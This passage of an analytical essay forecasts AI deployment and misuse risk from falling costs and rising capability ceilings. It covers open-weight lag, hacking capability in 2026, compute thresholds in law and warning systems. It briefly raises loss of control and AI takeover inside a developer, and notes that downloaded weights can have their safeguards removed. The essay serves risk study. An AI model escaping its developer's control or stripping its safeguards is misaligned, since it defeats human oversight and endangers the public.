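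Lower token prices would have changed little, because experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR also judged that a more economical set-up would lower costs without changing the horizons dramatically, because the agents' curves had flattened; the agents were limited by the improvements they could find.

These results may already be out of date. The Decoder points out that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. METR tested agents working without human help, and a person using an agent might do better than either would alone.

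### What buyers do

GDPval's figures imply that buyers of professional work would save money by switching to better models. If a model tries each task once and an expert does the task when that attempt isn't good enough, each extra percentage point of win rate saves an average of $3.61 of human work per task. GPT-5 costs about 50 cents more per task than o4-mini, but its win rate is 10 points higher, which saves about $36 of human work.

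There is little public evidence on what buyers do. OpenAI research, summarised by Newsroom America in December 2026, found that weekly requests to OpenAI's frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November. Technical departments led the growth, and benchmark gains were associated with faster growth in use.

This suggests that better models attract more work, but it doesn't show that buyers prefer quality to savings. A count of requests doesn't measure spending, and an automated agent can send many requests for one job. Requests to cheaper models may have grown even faster. OpenAI also sells these models. A better test would track how customers divide their spending among models before and after a new release, and again after a price cut on an old one.

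For some buyers, the best model isn't worth its price. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". This is their opinion, and they give no spending data to support it. GDPx is their own benchmark of the work they consider most valuable for frontier models, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. When they launched the benchmark in November, the best model scored only 12%. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, predict that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will be concentrated in fields where frontier models earn a high return. If so, spending on AI will mostly depend on what the best models can do, even if most tasks go to cheap models.

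### Which movement matters for which task

For short, frequent tasks that models already do well and that need little checking, the cost of reaching a fixed score determines when models are deployed. This includes work that nobody does today because paying a person would cost too much. For that work, H is the value of the result. For example, identifying the meanings of a million words with GPT-5.5 costs about $10,700. If the cost falls 10× a year, a company that values the result at $500 would have to wait 1.3 years, unless it can accept the slightly lower accuracy of a model that does the job for $35.

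For long projects and work that a professional must review, the deployment date depends mainly on what models can do and how reliably they do it. Forecasting that date means estimating when the success rate will exceed the ratio of review cost to the cost of having a human do the work, and price trends are almost no help with that. Cheaper review would also bring the date forward, and could do so by more than cheaper tokens would.

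For a capability that is very expensive at first, the ceiling determines when it appears, and the reduction factor determines how long it then takes to become competitive with human work. If the price falls 5× to 15× a year, a job that first costs 25 times the human price becomes competitive in 1.2 to 2 years. If the result is valuable enough, as it may be in chip design or drug discovery, buyers will pay the initial price without waiting.

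## Forecasting risk

A dangerous ability first becomes available when the best AI systems are capable enough and somebody is willing to pay what the ability then costs. Later, it becomes cheap enough for many people to afford. The first date matters more here than in most forecasts of deployment, because one government or criminal group with an expensive new form of attack could do enormous damage, whereas one company that automates a job at great expense hardly changes the economy.

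### The interval between the two dates

The crossing-time formula for deployment also gives the time between these two dates, with the budget of the many people who might misuse the ability in place of the human cost. An ability that first costs $100,000 must become 1,000 times cheaper to reach $100, which takes ln(1,000)/ln(r) years:

| Annual reduction factor | Years from $100,000 to $100 |
| --- | --- |
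| 15× | 2.6 |
| 10× | 3.0 |
| 5× | 4.3 |
| 3× | 6.3 |
| 1.4× (better hardware only) | 20.5 |

The cost of achieving a score may fall 30× in the first year after the most expensive models first reach it. If the cost then falls 5× to 10× a year, a total fall of 1,000× would take 2.5 to 3.2 years.

If cost is the only barrier to an ability, a tenfold increase in the largest budget anyone will commit brings the first date forward by one year if costs fall 10× a year, or by 2.1 years if they fall 3× a year. The second date does not change, so the interval between the two grows by the same amount. One rich actor's early success can therefore serve as a warning to everyone else, if they hear about it.

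If the ceiling holds the ability back, spending more doesn't help until a better model arrives, and the ability may then be fairly cheap from the start. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price, 30 million tokens cost $240 if they are all input and $1,200 if they are all output. If that cost fell 10× a year, it would reach $100 in about five to thirteen months. Failed runs would add to the cost, and the first models to finish the test may have had higher prices. A forecaster who assumes that every new ability starts at $100,000 could overestimate the interval by two years or more.

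### Who gets a dangerous ability first

In their argument about training costs, Pilz and colleagues imagine large investors who train the most capable models, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or small research groups with very little money. Capability X appears once a model's performance passes some threshold, and at first nobody can afford to train a model that good. As chips and methods improve, the large investors reach the threshold first, then the companies, and finally the individuals. By then, the same improvements may have taken the large investors to a further capability, Y.

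Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at a few large developers, which governments can supervise, and then spread to people they can't. Pilz and colleagues call the time between a capability's discovery and its spread to malicious actors a "critical period" for building defences. They want developers to test new models for dangerous capabilities and share the results with governments. Developers could also use their best models defensively, such as by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Where software can't provide a defence, governments could restrict physical inputs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA.

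A joint pause in development also depends on this interval, because it's likely to work only while few actors have the capability. The longer the pause lasts, the more actors can afford to break it.

The argument has several weak points, most of which are discussed in the paper. Large investors won't always reach dangerous capabilities first, because some of these capabilities may come from small specialised models. The protein predictor AlphaFold took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Developers may also fail to notice what their models can do until the public is using them, in which case part of the critical period passes before anyone starts work on a defence.

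Defence may also be much harder than attack. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with one protein predictor, for which no cure can be found even with a somewhat better one. If defence is that much harder, having the best model doesn't help much, and a longer interval helps only if governments use it to restrict access. The leaders' advantage also shrinks as performance approaches a ceiling, although they can still run many more copies of their models than an attacker can.

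### How released weights shorten the interval

The basic version of this model assumes that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. In practice they can also pay for access to someone else's model, download one or steal one. When people pay for access, the developer can still refuse harmful requests. Where such safeguards work, the price of access doesn't matter to an attacker, who must get hold of another model.

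Training a model with a given capability from scratch can take years to become affordable. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and hardware gets 1.4× cheaper each year, the dollar cost falls by a factor of 8.4 a year. A model that costs $100 million to train would then cost $100,000 after 3.2 years. But the wait ends as soon as any developer releases the weights of an equally capable model, and Pilz and colleagues stress that nobody can reverse such a release. People who download the weights still have to pay to run the model, but not to train it, and they can remove the safeguards.

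The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a better guide to the interval than the cost of training. Epoch AI measured this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its combined benchmark index. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher outright. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

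These averages probably understate the interval that matters for risk, partly because Epoch AI starts counting when the frontier moves past a level, not when it first reaches that level. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with an index score of 150.0. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 on 20 April with 151.6. Anyone preparing for open-weight models at GPT-5's level therefore had more than five months, and perhaps more than eight.

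Epoch AI gives two further reasons. Developers of open-weight models seem to train more heavily for public benchmarks, and closed developers sometimes keep their best models to themselves. *How far behind are open models* supports the first reason. It reports that open models were about 8 to 10 months behind on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. The gap on private benchmarks seems more relevant for forecasting misuse, since an attacker's task is unlikely to resemble a public test question.

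How quickly AI capabilities spread to individuals depends on what a home computer can run. In data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the lag was seven months on GPQA Diamond and 12 on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on one card, scored 74% in July 2025.

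| Comparison with the best closed models | Lag |
| --- | --- |
| Open-weight, Epoch AI's index, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight, Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Open-weight, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| One gaming card, four benchmarks, to August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

The figures for gaming graphics cards are the oldest of the recent figures. They may also overstate performance the most, because small models may do worse in real use than on benchmarks. None of these four benchmarks includes long tasks.

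### Whether small budgets catch up in the long run

Lags of a few months describe the recent past. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider what happens eventually if the leading developers keep raising their spending and others don't. After t years, the leader has b^t·C₀ of effective computation and a developer with a fixed budget has a^t·C₀, where b > a > 1. Both gain from better chips and methods, and only the leader gains from higher spending. Let P(C) be a smooth measure of performance that never falls as computation C grows. The gap closes if

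P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) → 0

as t grows.

On any bounded measure, such as the percentage of correct answers, the gap between the two developers' scores always closes, because both keep rising towards the same upper limit.

On an unbounded measure, and under a mild condition on how steadily P grows, the gap closes only if P(C)/ln(ln C) tends to zero. The double logarithm appears because the logarithms of the two amounts of computation are t·ln b + ln C₀ and t·ln a + ln C₀, and their ratio approaches the constant ln b/ln a. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, so a measure that grows like ln(ln C) leaves a permanent gap of fixed size. ln(ln C) grows extremely slowly. Squaring the computation, from 10^25 operations to 10^50, raises it only from 4.05 to 4.75, so the gap will persist on almost any unbounded measure that people care about.

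The choice of measure can therefore reverse the conclusion, even for the same two models. In the following invented example, both start by answering 90% of questions correctly. The leader's error rate falls tenfold every two years, and the fixed-budget model moves along the same path at 55% of the speed, the ratio Fogelson and colleagues get from estimates of past trends.

| Year | Leader | Fixed budget | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of error rates |
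| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 99% | 97.2% | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 99.99% | 99.78% | 0.21 | 22 |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 99.98% | 0.02 | 178 |

By year 6, the fixed-budget model has nearly caught up with the leader in percentage points, even though the ratio of its error rate to the leader's grows every year. On a task with 1,000 steps that must all go right, the leader succeeds 90% of the time in year 6 and the fixed-budget model 11%. For the same reason, the gap between the models on METR's time horizon, which has no upper limit, can keep growing while their success rates on tasks of any fixed length converge.

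Fogelson and colleagues apply this distinction to dangerous capabilities. Some harms depend on crossing a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Once a cheap model can do that, it hardly matters that the leader's model does it better. Other harms depend on quantities with no obvious limit, such as how many targets an attacker can handle or how fast an attack adapts to the defenders. There, the actors with the most computing power can keep an advantage, which is reassuring only if they are defending.

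Even where the gap eventually closes, it may first widen for years. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this using METR's data and a time horizon that doubles every seven months. Their constants imply that the leader's advantage on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and drops below five only in early 2032. They describe the illustration as stylised, and time horizons have recently doubled faster than every seven months.

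The wait for a new ability to become available at a fixed budget can lengthen even as the gap in scores closes. If performance at that budget improves at 55% of the leader's speed, an ability that the leader reaches T years after their common start becomes available at the fixed budget 0.82·T years later, so the wait is longer for each new ability. Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind, probably because their developers have raised their budgets too. If they stopped raising them, the lag would grow.

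The theorem applies equally to the budget for running a model. Fogelson and colleagues leave open the harder practical question of what happens when one side can spend more on both training and running, as a large developer usually can against a small attacker.

### The example of hacking in 2026

In April, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The model raised the ceiling on hacking capability. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but it was less clear how much it had improved at finding them.

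The best AI performance at hacking has risen again since. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC publication followed news that two models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, in which the testers had planted no flaw.

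On 24 November, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks reported by organisations, according to Alexander Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the tools gave attackers no ability that they would normally lack. The cost of an attack had therefore fallen while the level of ability stayed the same. The NCSC attributed the lower cost largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

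The attackers didn't need a model like Mythos Preview for what they were doing, so we can't conclude that the interval was five months, from April to September. If open-weight models are 8 to 10 months behind, one with the abilities that Mythos Preview had in April would appear between December 2026 and February 2027. If Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the trend adds to the lag, the date could be as late as September 2027. But resold access can give an attacker a closed model as soon as it's on sale.

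Defenders made some use of the time they had. By September, software companies had issued patches at record rates since an intelligence alliance's warning in June, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). By early November, some large providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) takes these figures from a speech by the head of the NCSC, who blamed the coming danger on old flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long.

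This supports Pilz and colleagues' idea that leading models can find flaws before weaker ones exploit them, but a patch protects only the organisations that install it. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If he is right, the time before weaker models catch up helps defenders less than it would if both sides could use new models equally quickly.

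### Testing at the largest budget

The date an ability first becomes available depends on the most anyone will spend, so a safety test with a small budget can miss an ability that already exists. Suppose a tester spends $1,000 per task and a government would spend $100,000. If cost is the obstacle and it falls 10× a year, the tester will first see the ability two years after the government could have had it. If it falls 3× a year, the delay is 4.2 years. AISI found steep gains at large budgets, which suggests this is a real problem for hacking tests.

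A tester who can't match a government's budget can at least check whether the score is still rising at the largest budget tested. The margin to leave also depends on how the developer plans to release the model. A developer that only sells access can repeat the test later and add restrictions, but one that releases the weights can't, so its test should cover what users might spend over the years the model is in circulation and allow for cheaper hardware and better software for running agents.

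The test should also come before the developer uses the model widely inside the company. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published charts that include three internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, as the Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A company's internal models can therefore be more capable than any model outsiders can measure, in which case a forecast based on public models will put the date a capability first appears too late.

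### When ability depends on spending after training

In the 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord argued that if developers improve their systems mainly by using more computation each time they run them, the first systems to match human ability may be too expensive to run in large numbers, which would give society more time to adjust. Stolen or released weights would also matter less, since whoever had them would still need a lot of computing power to run them. Rules based on training computation would work less well, because that measure would no longer indicate what a system can do.

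The first two effects are temporary if running costs fall 5× to 15× a year, and they may be small to begin with. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, one graphics card would need three and a half days to produce the 30 million tokens that the cheapest success on The Last Ones took, and a patient attacker could wait that long. The main obstacle is that models small enough for one card probably can't complete the test yet.

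Ord also distinguishes computation used for users' tasks from computation used inside a company to create better training data or improve the next model. In the second case, the improvement is built into the model's weights, so users don't pay for it again at each use. The public would then see neither high prices nor slow diffusion, and a company could considerably raise the best performance its models can reach before outsiders noticed. His essay therefore supports reporting large internal uses of computation as well as large training runs.

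### Thresholds for training computation

Some laws use training computation to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that general-purpose models pose systemic risks if they took more than 10^25 operations to train. California's SB 53, from 2025, uses 10^26. Training computation is an appealing measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

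Figures in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) weaken the case for the higher number. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Some of these models advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter notes in reply that Kaplan said only "most", so the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

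Epoch AI's data suggest that the lower number has a similar problem. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and has an index score of 148.2. Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 147.4 after an estimated 5 × 10^26. The newer model matched the older one with about a ninetieth of the computation, and falls below both thresholds. (Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.)

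A fixed computation threshold can't both keep covering the same ability and cover only the few developers at the frontier. To cover the same ability, it would have to fall as fast as methods improve. At about 6× a year, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 2.8 × 10^24 within two years, and the rule would soon apply to a great many developers. To cover only frontier developers, the threshold would have to follow the amount of computation they use, and other developers would reach today's dangerous abilities without oversight. A threshold still makes sense as a first filter for identifying frontier developers, because computation remains, in Kaplan's words, "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but rules aimed at particular abilities need tests of those abilities.

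Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another measure in November, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Each company would commit not to cross a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computation, so it avoids the main weakness of the thresholds. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. It also doesn't reflect the budget for running the model, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models more capable by increasing either one.

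The limits would also need careful spacing. Fogelson and colleagues approximate a model's error rate as proportional to the part of the loss that better training can remove. Under this approximation, a fall in that part from 0.02 to 0.01 halves the errors, as does a fall from 0.2 to 0.1, although the first looks ten times smaller on a chart of loss.

### Which movement gives the better warning

A rising ceiling is a better warning sign than falling cost for harms that need only one capable actor. These include an attack by a well-funded government and, above all, the loss of control over a system inside the company that built it. The danger of an AI takeover doesn't depend on whether ordinary people can afford the system, so the date when they can may not matter. Developers can also see the ceiling approaching a dangerous level before the ability exists, while they can still delay training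 or restrict access. They can't track an ability's cost until some model has it.

The capability ceiling is a poor guide to when harm becomes common. Organisations learned from the restriction of Mythos Preview in April that stronger attacks were possible, but cheap, familiar methods caused the rise in attacks from September. Falling cost is a better predictor of crime on that scale. It is also easier to measure, and forecasters can extrapolate it for a year or two with tolerable errors, except when the price drops suddenly because a developer releases weights or someone resells access.

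A warning system could track both by recording, for each dangerous task, the lowest cost at which any model completes it and the lowest cost at which an open-weight model does. Until a model succeeds, testers would report the score at the largest budget tested and whether the score was still rising as the budget grew. AISI already records the fewest tokens any model has needed for its hacking tasks, so adding prices and results for open-weight models would provide much of this record.
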